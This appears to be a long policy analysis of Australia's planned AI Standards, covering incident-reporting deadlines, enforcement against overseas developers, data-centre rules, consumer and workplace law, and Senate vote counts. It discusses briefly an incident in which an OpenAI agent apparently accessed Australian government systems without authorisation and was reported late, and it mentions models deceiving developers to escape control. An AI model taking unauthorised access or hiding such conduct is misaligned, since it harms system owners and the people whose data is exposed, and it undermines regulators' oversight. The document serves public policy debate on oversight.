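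If an AI agent entered a hospital's network and copied patient files, the hospital might have to report a cyber attack to one agency and a privacy breach to another, while the developer reported the agent's conduct to the AI regulator. A single reporting portal would save time and let officials match the reports. The government would also have to stop agencies from punishing the same conduct twice, or from each assuming that another was in charge. Confusion over who is in charge is a real danger, given that OpenAI's email took nine days to get from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office.

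### Reaching a company with nothing in Australia

Parliament can write a law that applies to conduct overseas, but enforcing it is harder. A July commentary in The Nightly's *Albanese announces AI Office and national standards* called the Prime Minister's task Sisyphean because no Western government had found an effective way to contain large technology companies. Two Australian cases suggest that governments' record is more mixed.

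In the first case, the consumer regulator sued Valve, an American company that sells video games online, for refusing to give refunds. Valve had no Australian office and argued that Australian consumer law did not apply. The courts disagreed and fined it $3 million. But Valve had more than two million Australian accounts and some servers in the country, so it had good reason to pay.

In the second case, the privacy regulator found in 2021 that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had broken Australian law by collecting people's photographs from the internet. It ordered Clearview to stop and to delete the images. A tribunal confirmed in 2023 that the law applied, although the company had no office or customers in Australia by then. In 2024 the regulator decided not to pursue the company further. Australia had little leverage over a company that did not need the Australian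 market.

Most leading developers resemble Valve more than Clearview. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to Australian businesses and consumers, and both want to expand. Against a company like that, the government has several options even if it owns no local property:

- It could require the company to appoint a local representative to receive legal notices. The EU requires this of foreign developers of general-purpose models, and South Korea requires it of large foreign AI companies.
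- A court could direct Australian customers to pay what they owe the company towards its fine.
- Government departments could stop buying its products. In 2025 Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from federal government devices.
- As a last resort, the regulator could seek orders against app stores, cloud providers or internet providers that carry the service.

The local representative is the cheapest option and the most useful in ordinary cases, but it helps only if the representative can answer questions and the company backs what they say. Collecting a fine from an American company's assets in the United States would be difficult because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

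Blocking a service would harm every Australian business that relied on it, and many users could get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Blocking would be almost useless against a developer that publishes its model files, because people could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.

The phrase "wanting to operate in Australia" leaves another gap. A developer might sell nothing to Australians but still test an agent that breaks into an Australian hospital's computers. If the duties depend on doing business in the country, they would not apply to that developer. The bill could also cover developers whose models cause harm in Australia, as the criminal law does for some foreign hackers. This would close the gap in the law, but such a company would be as hard to pursue as Clearview.

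Australian courts may also be reluctant to make orders that govern conduct everywhere. In 2024 the Federal Court refused to extend an order that would have made the social media company X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. An order to keep an unsafe model away from Australians would be easier to defend than one stopping its release in every country. But an unsafe agent could still reach Australian websites from wherever its developer runs it.

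### What other laws already require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and give state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties, with a general deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

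Neither law requires an outside audit. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. For a serious cyber security breach, including a cyber attack involving the model, the first report is due within five days. The EU can also demand access to a model, evaluate it and restrict its sale.

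The table shows how these deadlines would apply to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported after 83 days. This assumes that each rule covered the breach and that each deadline ran from 12 August, when the company had already recorded it.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Days after the breach | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | A state office |
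| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | 59 | The EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 69 | The state's emergency services office |

Even the shortest deadline would have left a delay of eight weeks between the breach and the report. If better monitoring had let the company find the breach within a week, it could have taken all 15 days that California allows and still reported by 11 July, 22 days after the breach. Australia should therefore work on how quickly companies detect breaches, as well as on whether "rapidly" means one day or three.

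As the last column shows, a company can comply with each of these foreign laws without notifying the Australian government, so they are a poor substitute for an Australian law. California's emergency officials might pass on a warning about an Australian website, but SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the Australian government.

The rules also may not have covered the incident. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, such as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause US$1 billion in damage. Its definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent reading some files on a statistics website would probably not qualify. New York's definition is similar. The EU code is more likely to cover the breach because it refers to cyber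 attacks, but OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious or that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applied.

An Australian duty could therefore add something valuable if it covered unauthorised access to other people's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. The rapid review's phrase "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" would cover such access. If Parliament instead copied California's definition for consistency, the law might not have required a company to report the breach that prompted it.

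### Whether Australia's framework is a world first

Headlines in July called the plan "world-first", while the Prime Minister's release called it a "world leading framework". Albanese's claim to be first was fairly narrow at the time, because it concerned data centres and training. The November duties make a broad claim to be first much harder to defend.

Nearly every duty has a precedent. California already requires published frameworks and incident reports. The EU has had rules on testing, risk and security since 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, so Australia would not be the first to regulate frontier safety even among individual countries. South Korea also has a single national AI law, though it doesn't impose the power and water duties that Australia plans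 for data centres.

Australia could still be the first country to put data centre resources, conditions for training and frontier safety into one framework, but that would be little evidence that each part is good. Separate laws might work just as well and would let Parliament pass the safety duties without waiting for an agreement on gas or copyright.

The "failure to prevent" offence the government is considering might be more original. The American state laws rely on civil penalties and the EU relies on administrative fines, so a specific crime would go further than either.

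Albanese's November description, "world-leading", is a fairer standard to test. To lead on incident reporting, Australia would need a broader definition of an incident than California's and a deadline at least as short as New York's. To lead on evaluation, it would have to give its testers as much access to models as the EU can demand, and enough staff to use it. Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise, but a parliamentary committee there found that the country lacked statutory powers to get access to models. An Australian institute with both the expertise and the powers would be unusual.

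### Would the duties drive investment away?

OpenAI has accepted at least part of the plan, with Kwon telling the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June. This was an easy concession, since the company was apologising for its own delay and faces similar rules elsewhere. Supporting a reporting duty is also a much smaller commitment than accepting large fines or letting government testers examine unreleased models.

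The case against heavy penalties is that companies might delay new models in Australia or invest in countries with lighter rules. The Productivity Commission made a related argument against the mandatory guardrails in 2025. Australia has about 28 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer might accept costly rules to keep its European customers but not its Australian ones. Meta and Apple have both delayed AI features in Europe, citing regulation. Similar delays in Australia could leave businesses there with older tools than their competitors.

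The government replies that good rules attract investors. Albanese said in July that "Getting this right will enhance our appeal to international investors", according to Computer Weekly, and pointed to greater clarity and faster approvals. EconoTimes reports that the government makes the same argument for the November duties, saying they will build trust as well as attract investment. The argument is stronger for the data centre rules, because clear conditions can speed up planning decisions. Australia has no approval process for AI models that the safety duties could speed up.

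A stronger reply is that the duties would apply to models sold in Australia, wherever they are built. A developer could not avoid them by serving Australians from a data centre in Texas instead of Sydney. The duties might affect whether companies sell to Australia, but they should have little effect on where companies build. The main exception is that a court can more easily seize property in Australia. A rule that applied only to models trained in Australia, like the committee's proposal for early access, would be much more likely to drive investment away.

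The government could also reduce the cost of complying without weakening the duties. It could accept frameworks that companies have already written for California or the EU, as long as those frameworks meet Australia's minimum content, and use the same reporting form as other regulators. Companies would then need to do extra work only for new requirements, such as giving notice of intrusions into Australian systems. Large fines for hiding an intrusion should not trouble a developer that intends to report it, but companies have better reason to fear large fines for breaching vague duties, because even a careful developer could not be sure it had complied.

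## Who the law would cover and what governs everyone else

The AI Standards, including the frontier safety duties, would not apply to most organisations that use AI in Australia. Other laws already bind these organisations, and on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed another, a digital duty of care that covers AI chatbots.

### A test for coverage

The proposed duties depend on what an organisation does, so it would need to ask three questions:

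1. Does it run a large data centre? If so, it would have duties on power, water, communities and skills. The reported threshold is 30 megawatts. Mansour and colleagues expect the rules to exclude small "edge" centres, which sit close to their users, and the data centres that companies keep on their own premises.
2. Does it train large AI models in Australia? If so, it would have to meet conditions on security, local research and support for creators. The government has published no size threshold for these.
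3. Does it develop frontier models and offer them in Australia? If so, the six safety duties would apply wherever it is based.

Each activity the law covers would bring only its own duties. A telecommunications company with a 50 megawatt data centre would have to supply power for the centre, but the AI Standards would not regulate the chatbot that answers the company's customers.

The table applies the test to five cases. An answer is "settled" if everything the government has announced supports it, "proposed" if it depends on an announced rule that Parliament has not passed, and "unknown" if it depends on a detail that nobody has published.

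| Organisation | Would the AI Standards cover it? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatt data centre | No | Proposed |
| 120 megawatt data centre | Yes, with the heaviest duties | Proposed for a new centre; unknown for an existing one |
| Overseas frontier developer | Yes, if it offers its models in Australia | Proposed; the definition of "frontier" is unknown |
| University training a small model | Probably not | Unknown |
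| Bank using a bought-in model to screen loans | No | Settled |

The 20 megawatt centre would be exempt only if the 30 megawatt threshold is kept, and there is an argument for lowering it. The AEMC describes a single fault in Virginia in July 2024 that took 1,500 megawatts of load off the grid at once, spread across 60 data centres at an average of 25 megawatts each. Some of those centres were probably much larger, but a cluster of fairly small ones can clearly cause trouble that no single one could.

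The 120 megawatt centre is well above every proposed threshold, so its age matters more than its size. The Australian Government applied its March expectations to "new or expanded developments", and in July Gilbert + Tobin described the planned rules as applying to new large-scale operators. If the bill follows that approach, the rules would not apply to a centre that opened in 2025 until its owner expanded it. The bill would then need to specify whether adding 20 megawatts makes the rules apply to the whole site or just the extension, which would be too small to be covered on its own.

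An overseas developer of frontier models could have safety duties without being subject to the rules on power or training. If Anthropic runs Claude at a site in Queensland but trains it elsewhere, Anthropic would have the safety duties, the site's owner would probably have the power duties, and the training conditions would apply to neither. It is less clear whether the safety duties would still apply to a developer that has fallen behind. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) describes the companies affected as developers of "the most sophisticated AI models", but a model that fits that description one year may no longer fit it the next.

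Whether the law would cover the university depends on a training threshold that has not been specified. In November, the federal parliamentary committee on AI backed conditions on companies that train advanced models, according to Telecompaper, which suggests that small academic models are not the target. Copyright law applies to the university either way, though the exception for research or study might cover some of its copying.

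In July, it was harder to predict whether the law would cover the bank. The day after Albanese's speech, Gadens advised organisations that deploy AI tools to prepare for a mandatory framework. That was reasonable at the time because the government had given no detail on models, data protection or ethical practice, as CRN's *Industry responds to Government's proposed AI standards and data centre rules* noted. Every detail since then has concerned data centres, training or frontier developers, which leaves the bank outside the framework.

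### What already binds the bank

Australia's consumer law bans misleading conduct by any business, and a parallel law does the same for financial services. In 2022 the Federal Court fined the hotel comparison site Trivago $44.7 million for telling customers it would help them find the cheapest rooms while its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more. The consumer regulator won without an AI law, although it needed expert evidence to show the court how the algorithm worked.

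Lending law also requires the bank to make reasonable inquiries about a borrower's finances and refuse an unsuitable loan. The bank cannot blame a software supplier if it fails to do either. If it turns someone down partly because of a credit report, it must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied the report.

Discrimination law covers the bank even if it never meant to treat anyone unfairly. Suppose it receives 5,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups with similar finances, and its model refuses 20 per cent of one group and 26 per cent of the other, a difference of 300 refusals. This could be unlawful even if the model was not given anyone's race, because the law also prohibits unreasonable conditions that disadvantage one group. But a case usually starts with a complaint from an affected person, and none of the 1,300 refused applicants in the second group can tell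 whether they are among the extra 300. The bank could find the disparity in its own records in an afternoon, but discrimination law does not specifically require it to look.

The Privacy Act limits what personal information the bank may collect and how it may use it. The Act exempts most businesses with annual turnover of $3 million or less, and it does not cover most of what private employers do with staff records. Both exemptions matter for AI because small firms can now buy the same screening tools as banks, and employers use AI to monitor their staff.

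### The rules on automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose some of their automated decisions. Parliament passed this change in 2024 and gave organisations two years to prepare. According to Mills, the requirement applies to substantially automated decisions that use personal information and have a significant legal or similar effect on someone. The organisation's privacy policy must set out the kinds of personal information the system uses and the types of decisions it produces.

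The bank could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve each recommendation, because they also apply when a computer does something substantially and directly related to the decision. But the bank could probably comply by stating that it uses software to assess loan applications from income, spending and credit history. It would not have to tell a refused applicant that the software had recommended refusing her, explain why, or have a person reconsider the application. In 2023 the government agreed that people should be able to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but it left that right out of the 2024 Act.

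A badly written privacy policy is unlikely to attract a penalty near the Privacy Act's maximum, so the main benefit of the rules may be indirect. To write the policy, a business has to find out which of its systems make important decisions, and many businesses may never have listed them.

### The consumer safety priorities

On 20 July, five days after Albanese announced the AI Standards, six ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The five priorities deal with how people encounter AI in daily life.

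| Priority | Minister in charge | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Anika Wells, communications | Parliament passed the law on 25 November |
| Second round of privacy reform | Michelle Rowland, attorney-general | Consultation |
| AI safety at work | Amanda Rishworth, employment | Talks between government, employers and unions |
| Consumer law | Andrew Leigh, competition | Study of options |
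| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Michelle Rowland | Framework in development |

Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy around AI governance but questioned the messaging about "priorities". That doubt has some basis, since the ministers said they were building on "ongoing efforts", and four of the five items are commitments to talks, studies or a framework rather than a law.

The digital duty of care is the exception. It requires online services to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens, as similar laws in the European Union and Britain do, and it covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and give users under 18 more protection from pornography and material about suicide and eating disorders, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026).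 A company offering teenagers a companion chatbot would presumably have to assess what it tells a user who mentions self-harm. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that the bill also provided for removal notices for fake nude images.

The government originally proposed a maximum penalty of $109 million (about US$72 million) under the online safety law. It needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and their amendments raised the maximum to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). For a company with revenue of US$30 billion, that is US$1.5 billion, about 20 times the original figure. This is a useful precedent for the AI Standards because Parliament has shown that it will pass a fine large enough for the biggest AI companies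 to notice.

The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that the law had "vaguely defined" harms and would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor called it "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The complaint about vagueness deserves an answer, because a company facing a huge fine under an unclear rule has good reason to remove too much. Whether that happens will depend on how the regulator interprets "seriously harmful". The law covers harmful material and conduct online, so it would not help the people whom the bank's model wrongly refused.

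Leigh's review of consumer law covers two newer problems. One is surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses what it knows about each customer to set an individual price. It might charge one customer $40 for an item and charge $52 to another whose browsing suggests she is in a hurry. This is generally legal if the shop does not mislead her. The other is agentic commerce, in which an AI agent shops on a person's behalf. Consumer law protects people from misleading claims, but it is unclear how well it works if a website deceives only the agent.

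In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt recommended new laws on automated government decisions, but three years later ministers were still promising to develop a framework. Meanwhile, agencies are adopting AI. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reported in October that the prospect of automated decisions in the public service was reviving memories of the Robodebt scandal.

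### The case for a general AI Act

The AI Standards would regulate data centres and AI developers, and leave most harmful uses to the laws described above. In July Matulionyte said the government needed to do much more work on risks including misinformation, deceptive deepfakes and health apps that give unsafe advice. The November duties address some dangers of frontier models, but a small company could cause any of these harms with an ordinary model.

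The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate inquiry, recommended a broader, dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. This was the most ambitious of the three options in the government's guardrails proposal. The law would have defined high risk by general principles and added a list of examples, including large language models. FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* reports that the Financial Services Union, whose members work in banks and insurers, supported the idea.

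The main advantage of such a law is that it would require someone to look for harm. Under the guardrails the inquiry wanted to enact, the bank would have had to test its model before using it, monitor the results and keep records for the authorities. It could have found the 300 extra refusals without a complaint, which no applicant was in a position to make.

In its April response to the inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. A single law for everything people do with electricity would make little sense, and the same could be said of a law that covers hospitals, banks and film studios just because they all use AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, instead makes every organisation responsible for the harms of its own AI.

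The electricity comparison only partly supports the government's position. Australia has no general law on the uses of electricity, but it has safety standards that household appliances must meet before anyone can sell them. Those standards are fairly close to what the Senate inquiry wanted for risky AI.

The targeted laws that the government prefers have also been slow. The digital duty of care took two years to pass after the government first announced it in November 2024, and the framework for automated decisions has already taken longer. A general Act might be no faster, given that the government dropped its last attempt after 15 months. But with separate laws, the government has to repeat the whole process for each new problem.

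Other countries offer less support for a general Act than its advocates sometimes suggest. Matulionyte notes that the EU has weakened and delayed parts of its AI Act, that South Korea's law is much less strict and that Japan relies on voluntary guidance. The EU classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the resulting duties will not apply until December 2027, after the postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so a bank in Paris does not have to meet them yet either. These delays are mostly evidence of pressure from industry, though, and don't show that the older laws protect people well.

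The objection seems weak for banks and quite strong for hiring. Banks are subject to lending laws and close supervision, and their staff have checked credit models for decades. An employer that buys software to sort CVs has none of these safeguards, and the applicants it rejects know even less than a bank's customers do. A sensible compromise would be to require testing and records for the decisions that organisations must disclose from 10 December. The government would not need a new definition of high-risk AI, because Parliament has already decided that those decisions are significant. It would, however, have to address the exemption for small businesses.

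### Jobs and AI at work

Unions welcomed the AI safety regulator, but much of what worries them is outside its proposed role. On 10 November, the day Albanese announced the regulator, Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it expanded its use of AI. The ACTU cited this along with sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the design software company Canva. It wants legal protections in place before any company trains frontier models in Australia, and workers' rights that apply when employers use AI to cut jobs or make work more intense. None of the six duties would let the regulator question Qantas about redundancies, though it could pursue OpenAI over an unsafe model.

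The Australian Services Union told the parliamentary committee that employers' and developers' interests were driving an uncoordinated rollout of AI, and asked for more openness about changes employers expect to make (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). Gerard Dwyer, who leads the shop workers' union, argues in the John Curtin Research Centre's *AI For All of Us* (2026) that political choices will decide whether AI benefits everyone or a select few.

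Current workplace law gives employees some protection. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty AI alert can claim unfair dismissal. Employers must also identify and minimise risks to workers' physical and mental health before anyone is hurt. The 2024 Senate inquiry thought this approach could be extended to the risks of AI at work, according to HRD's *Unions express support for Senate report's recommendations*. The idea is promising because safety inspectors can act without waiting for a worker to sue. It would help the supermarket employee who received warnings from a checkout monitoring system more than it would help the staff at Qantas, since losing a job to automation is not a safety breach.

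The Qantas case shows where workplace law stops. In 2025 the Federal Court fined the company $90 million for illegally outsourcing the work of about 1,800 ground staff. The outsourcing was illegal because Qantas could not disprove that it had acted partly to prevent industrial action. An employer that replaces staff with AI to save money has a lawful reason, and generally has to consult them, try to find them other work and pay them out.

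A House of Representatives committee proposed going further in early 2025, after an inquiry into the future of work. According to IDM's *AI in the Workplace*, the committee's 21 recommendations included treating AI used in employment decisions as high-risk and banning final decisions without human oversight. Employers must also answer for decisions that AI drives, according to the foreword to the committee's report. Business groups attacked the findings, and InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules* quotes a warning that some of the changes would increase "union power by stifling innovation".

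Employers reasonably worry about delay, because a company that has to negotiate over every software update will adopt useful tools slowly, and a small one may give up. But a duty to consult does not give anyone a veto, and employers also lose if their staff distrust the tools. Research by the payroll company ADP, reported by Dynamic Business, found that 44 per cent of Australian workers use AI several times a week but only 13 per cent expect it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year. Concern about union power is also no reason to let a computer sack someone without a person checking the decision.

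The government has promised much less than the House committee recommended. The Australian Government (2026) responded to the committee's report in March, and in July it made AI safety at work one of five subjects for a forum with employers and unions. Any agreements the forum produces would bind nobody unless Parliament or an employer acted on them. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that Albanese promised consultation on skills and workplace adoption in his July speech but did not specifically address the threat to jobs.

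In November the parliamentary committee on AI heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them. It recommended that the government "encourage" earlier and genuine consultation before an AI tool goes into use. Encouragement would add little to the current rules. Most industry awards, which set minimum conditions for employees, already require employers to consult about major technological change, but only after they have made a definite decision. By then a company may have signed the contract for the software. Requiring consultation before the decision would take a small change in wording and give workers a chance to influence which system their employer buys and what it may be used for.

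## The path from announcement to Act

Every duty in the AI Standards still depends on a bill, and no bill had appeared by early December 2026. The government has held its main public consultation and won general support from the states. The remaining steps will settle the definitions, thresholds and penalties that ministers have left open.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What it can change |
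|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 July 2026 | Set the first subjects: large data centres and AI training |
| Joint Select Committee on AI | Began 20 August; reported by 24 November | Nothing directly, but it showed where the major parties agree |
| State agreement | 26 August | Loosened the rule on energy sources |
| Public consultation | 18 September to 9 October | Thresholds and the detail of each duty |
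| Safety additions | 10 November; more consultation to come | Added duties for frontier companies and a regulator |
| Drafting | No bill yet | Turns aims into definitions, powers and penalties |
| Exposure draft | Optional | Lets outsiders find problems before Parliament debates the bill |
| Introduction | Planned for early 2027 | Fixes the text that Parliament starts from |
| Committee scrutiny | Usual, but not compulsory | Recommends amendments |
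| Votes in both houses | To come | Can amend, pass or reject the bill |
| Royal assent | To come | Nothing; it makes the bill an Act |
| Commencement | To come | Decides when each duty begins |
| Detailed rules | To come | Can set and later alter thresholds, deadlines and tests |

### Three versions of the deadline

In his July speech, Albanese said the government would "aim to bring the legislation to Parliament early next year". *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reported the same plan. The media release he issued that day with two other ministers went further, saying the standards were "expected to be legislated early next year". Commonwealth Bank's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026), which drew on a report by the news agency AAP, gave a third version.

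These promises differ, so the government could keep one and break another. Suppose it introduces a bill on 1 March 2027 and Parliament passes it on 24 June. The government would have kept the promise in the speech and would probably have a law within a year, but few people would call late June "early". If Parliament passed the bill in August instead, the government would have kept only the promise in the speech.

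The speech is the safest guide to timing, because a government controls when it introduces a bill but not when the Senate finishes considering it. Even the introduction date has become less certain. EconoTimes reported that in November the government gave no date for the bill and planned more work and consultation first.

A bill introduced in late March 2027 would have to pass during the budget sittings to become law within a year of the speech. Parliament usually returns in early February, breaks around Easter, which falls on 28 March in 2027, and comes back for the May budget. It then rises in late June or early July and does not sit again until August.

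### What the consultation left out

PM&C took submissions on its September paper for three weeks. It said it would consider them alongside "targeted stakeholder engagement" and its work with other governments. Companies and industry groups included in that engagement can keep arguing their case after the public deadline.

The consultation closed 32 days before Albanese announced the six safety duties and the regulator. The September paper raised incident reporting, but the public has had no comparable chance to comment on the whole safety package. Another three-week consultation starting in mid-January would close in early February, leaving officials only a few weeks to read the responses and revise the bill before March. The government could meet its timetable by consulting only selected companies, but it would then hear mostly from the developers it plans to regulate.

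### What the parliamentary committee can and cannot do

Both houses appointed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August and gave it until 30 November to report. According to Baker McKenzie, it could examine anything it considered related to AI. Its listed subjects included productivity, barriers to adoption, Australian AI capability, jobs, copyright, national security, deepfakes and the adequacy of existing law. Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* described the committee as part of three years of sustained attention to AI by Australian policymakers, including the 2024 Senate inquiry.

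The Coalition claims credit for the idea of a joint select committee on AI. In Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, three of its frontbenchers said they were pleased that the government had backed "the Opposition's initiative". This gave the Coalition a stake in the committee's work but did not commit it to voting for any bill.

The committee sent Albanese a letter with early advice on 12 October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference. If the accusation is true, the letter is weaker evidence of the committee's independent view. The final report is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it came with a long, public dissent.

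Dynamic Business counts more than 40 recommendations in the final report. None of them binds the government, which has no firm deadline for responding. The Senate inquiry into AI reported in November 2024, and the government responded on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later. At that pace, a response to the new report would arrive around March 2028. The bill should come long before then and will show which recommendations the government has accepted.

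### From Cabinet to a draft bill

Ministers decide the policy, and specialist government lawyers then write the bill. Drafting often exposes disagreements that vague wording in a speech can hide. For example, a minister can promise rules for "large" data centres without saying whether "large" refers to a site's grid connection or its average electricity use, but the bill must specify which.

Labor's members of Parliament also discuss bills before ministers introduce them. That gives Ed Husic, the former industry minister, and Labor critics of the copyright proposals a chance to seek changes in private. Major regulation normally needs a published analysis of its costs and benefits, although the Prime Minister can grant an exemption. EconoTimes noted in November that the government had published no estimate of what the safety duties would cost companies.

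The government could then release an exposure draft, a complete bill published for comment before it is introduced. It did this in January 2026 with a bill on antisemitism, hate and extremism. Parliament's joint committee on intelligence and security made four recommendations on the draft in its *PJCIS report on Exposure Draft Legislation*. The government dropped a proposed racial vilification offence that lacked Senate support and split the rest into two bills. It passed the hate crime measures with Liberal votes and the gun measures with Greens votes.

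That episode suggests how an exposure draft could help the AI Standards. Engineers could point out a reporting deadline that starts at the wrong moment, and ministers could learn which parts lacked a majority. A six-week comment period starting in February would delay the bill's introduction until late March at the earliest, but fixing an error in a draft is much easier than asking Parliament to amend an Act.

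### Counting votes in the Senate

Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives in 2025, so it can pass the bill there on its own. But it has no majority in the Senate, where a bill needs 39 votes if all 76 senators vote, because a tie defeats it.

*Landslide*, a study of the 2025 election, counted 29 Labor senators and ten Greens, together exactly enough to pass legislation. Labor gained another senator in 2026 when Tammy Tyrrell, a Tasmanian independent, joined the party, according to SBS's *'I will not apologise'*. The Coalition lost a senator on 25 November when Leah Blyth left the Liberals. The next day she took a seat with One Nation, a right-wing populist party, giving it five senators, according to Inquisitr's *Leah Blyth becomes One Nation's first South Australian senator* (2026).

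Labor now has 30 senators, the Coalition 26, the Greens 10 and One Nation 5. The other five are the independents David Pocock and Lidia Thorpe, and one senator each from the Jacqui Lambie Network, United Australia and Australia's Voice.

| Labor votes with | Total | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| The Greens | 40 | 1 |
| The whole Coalition | 56 | 17 |
| The Liberals without the Nationals | 52 | 13 |
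| Every crossbench senator except the Greens | 40 | 1 |

The last route is hardly realistic because it would need nine votes from a group of ten senators who agree on very little. In practice, Labor has to win over either the Greens or the Liberals.

The Coalition shares many of Labor's aims. The joint committee backed frontier training in Australia as well as data centres, Telecompaper reports. The Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, the committee's co-chair, told reporters in October that copyright holders need control over their material and "of course" should be compensated, according to Xinhua. But the Coalition has attacked the leaked copyright options and doubted that the federal government can impose energy rules on the states. It has not seen a bill and may not support one, even though it agrees with many of the aims.

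The Greens have less in common with the government on data centres, but they have shown they will bargain. In November they supplied the votes for the digital duty of care after Labor accepted much larger fines. They could make a similar demand over the penalties for frontier companies. The Greens oppose new gas projects, so letting gas plants meet the duty to add new supply would make the bill harder for them to support and easier for the Coalition.

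Pocock set out the most detailed alternative in a 69-page dissent from the joint committee's report. According to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), published in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he wants a pause on data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue and a ban on gas as a primary power source. He also wants transitional arrangements that bring existing centres under the rules. That would address companies building early to avoid the law, but it would change the costs of projects that investors have already financed. A phased start for existing centres would be fairer than a full exemption or immediate compliance.

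Labor does not need Pocock's vote if it has the Greens' votes. His dissent may still matter, because the Greens could make parts of it a condition of their support.

### What senators can do to the bill

The Senate can send a bill to one of its committees, which takes submissions, holds hearings and recommends changes. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined the digital duty of care bill after the House had amended it. The committee had three Labor members, including the chair, two Liberals and one member from the Greens. The chair of such a committee has a casting vote, so the main recommendation usually favours the government. The dissenting reports are often more useful for predicting the outcome, because they show what the other parties will try to amend.

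The government cannot always control the length of an inquiry. The Coalition and the Greens have 36 votes between them, so with three more senators they could order a long inquiry or amend the bill against Labor's wishes. With two more, they could defeat the bill on a tied vote. Their disagreements make joint amendments on gas less likely, but they might well combine to seek more parliamentary control over ministers or stronger protection for creators.

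### A comparison with the social media age limit

Albanese often cites the social media age limit as proof that Australia can act early, and it also shows how fast Parliament can move. On 10 September 2024 he announced that the government would legislate a minimum age, though he did not settle on 16 until November. The Coalition supported the idea. A Senate committee accepted submissions for about a day, received roughly 15,000 and reported five days after the bill was introduced.

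The table applies the intervals that followed that introduction to an AI bill introduced on 1 March 2027, a date chosen only for illustration.

| Stage | Social media age limit | Days since announcement | AI Standards at the same pace | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10 September 2024 | 0 | 15 July 2026 | 0 |
| Introduction | 21 November 2024 | 72 | 1 March 2027 | 229 |
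| Final passage | 29 November 2024 | 80 | 9 March 2027 | 237 |
| Royal assent | 10 December 2024 | 91 | 20 March 2027 | 248 |
| Main duty begins | 10 December 2025 | 456 | 20 March 2028 | 614 |

The AI Standards are moving more slowly than the social media limit, which became an Act in 91 days. By 6 December, 144 days after the July speech, there was still no bill for the Standards. The delay is partly to the government's credit, since one day of submissions would be far too little for rules on electricity, water, copyright and frontier models. The social media law also imposed only one main duty and did not need the states to change how they run an electricity market.

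A three-month inquiry would suit the AI bill better. If Parliament then passed the bill in June 2027 and gave companies a year to prepare, the duties would begin in mid-2028. The next federal election is due by May 2028, so a new government might be able to change the law before anyone had to comply. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor has already promised to repeal the digital duty of care, which makes this a real possibility.

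The bill can set different start dates for different duties. A developer could begin reporting incidents within weeks of royal assent, because it needs only a monitoring system and an official to contact, while the owner of a data centre may need years to get a wind farm built. Separate dates would let the government bring in the easiest safety duties quickly without setting an impossible deadline for the power duties.

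### What could delay the bill or shrink it

The November additions made the bill more useful but harder to finish. Officials still have to define a frontier company, design a regulator and decide how it would punish overseas companies. If that takes too long, the government could introduce the data centre rules first and leave the safety duties for a second bill, which would compete for time with everything else the government wanted to do before the election.

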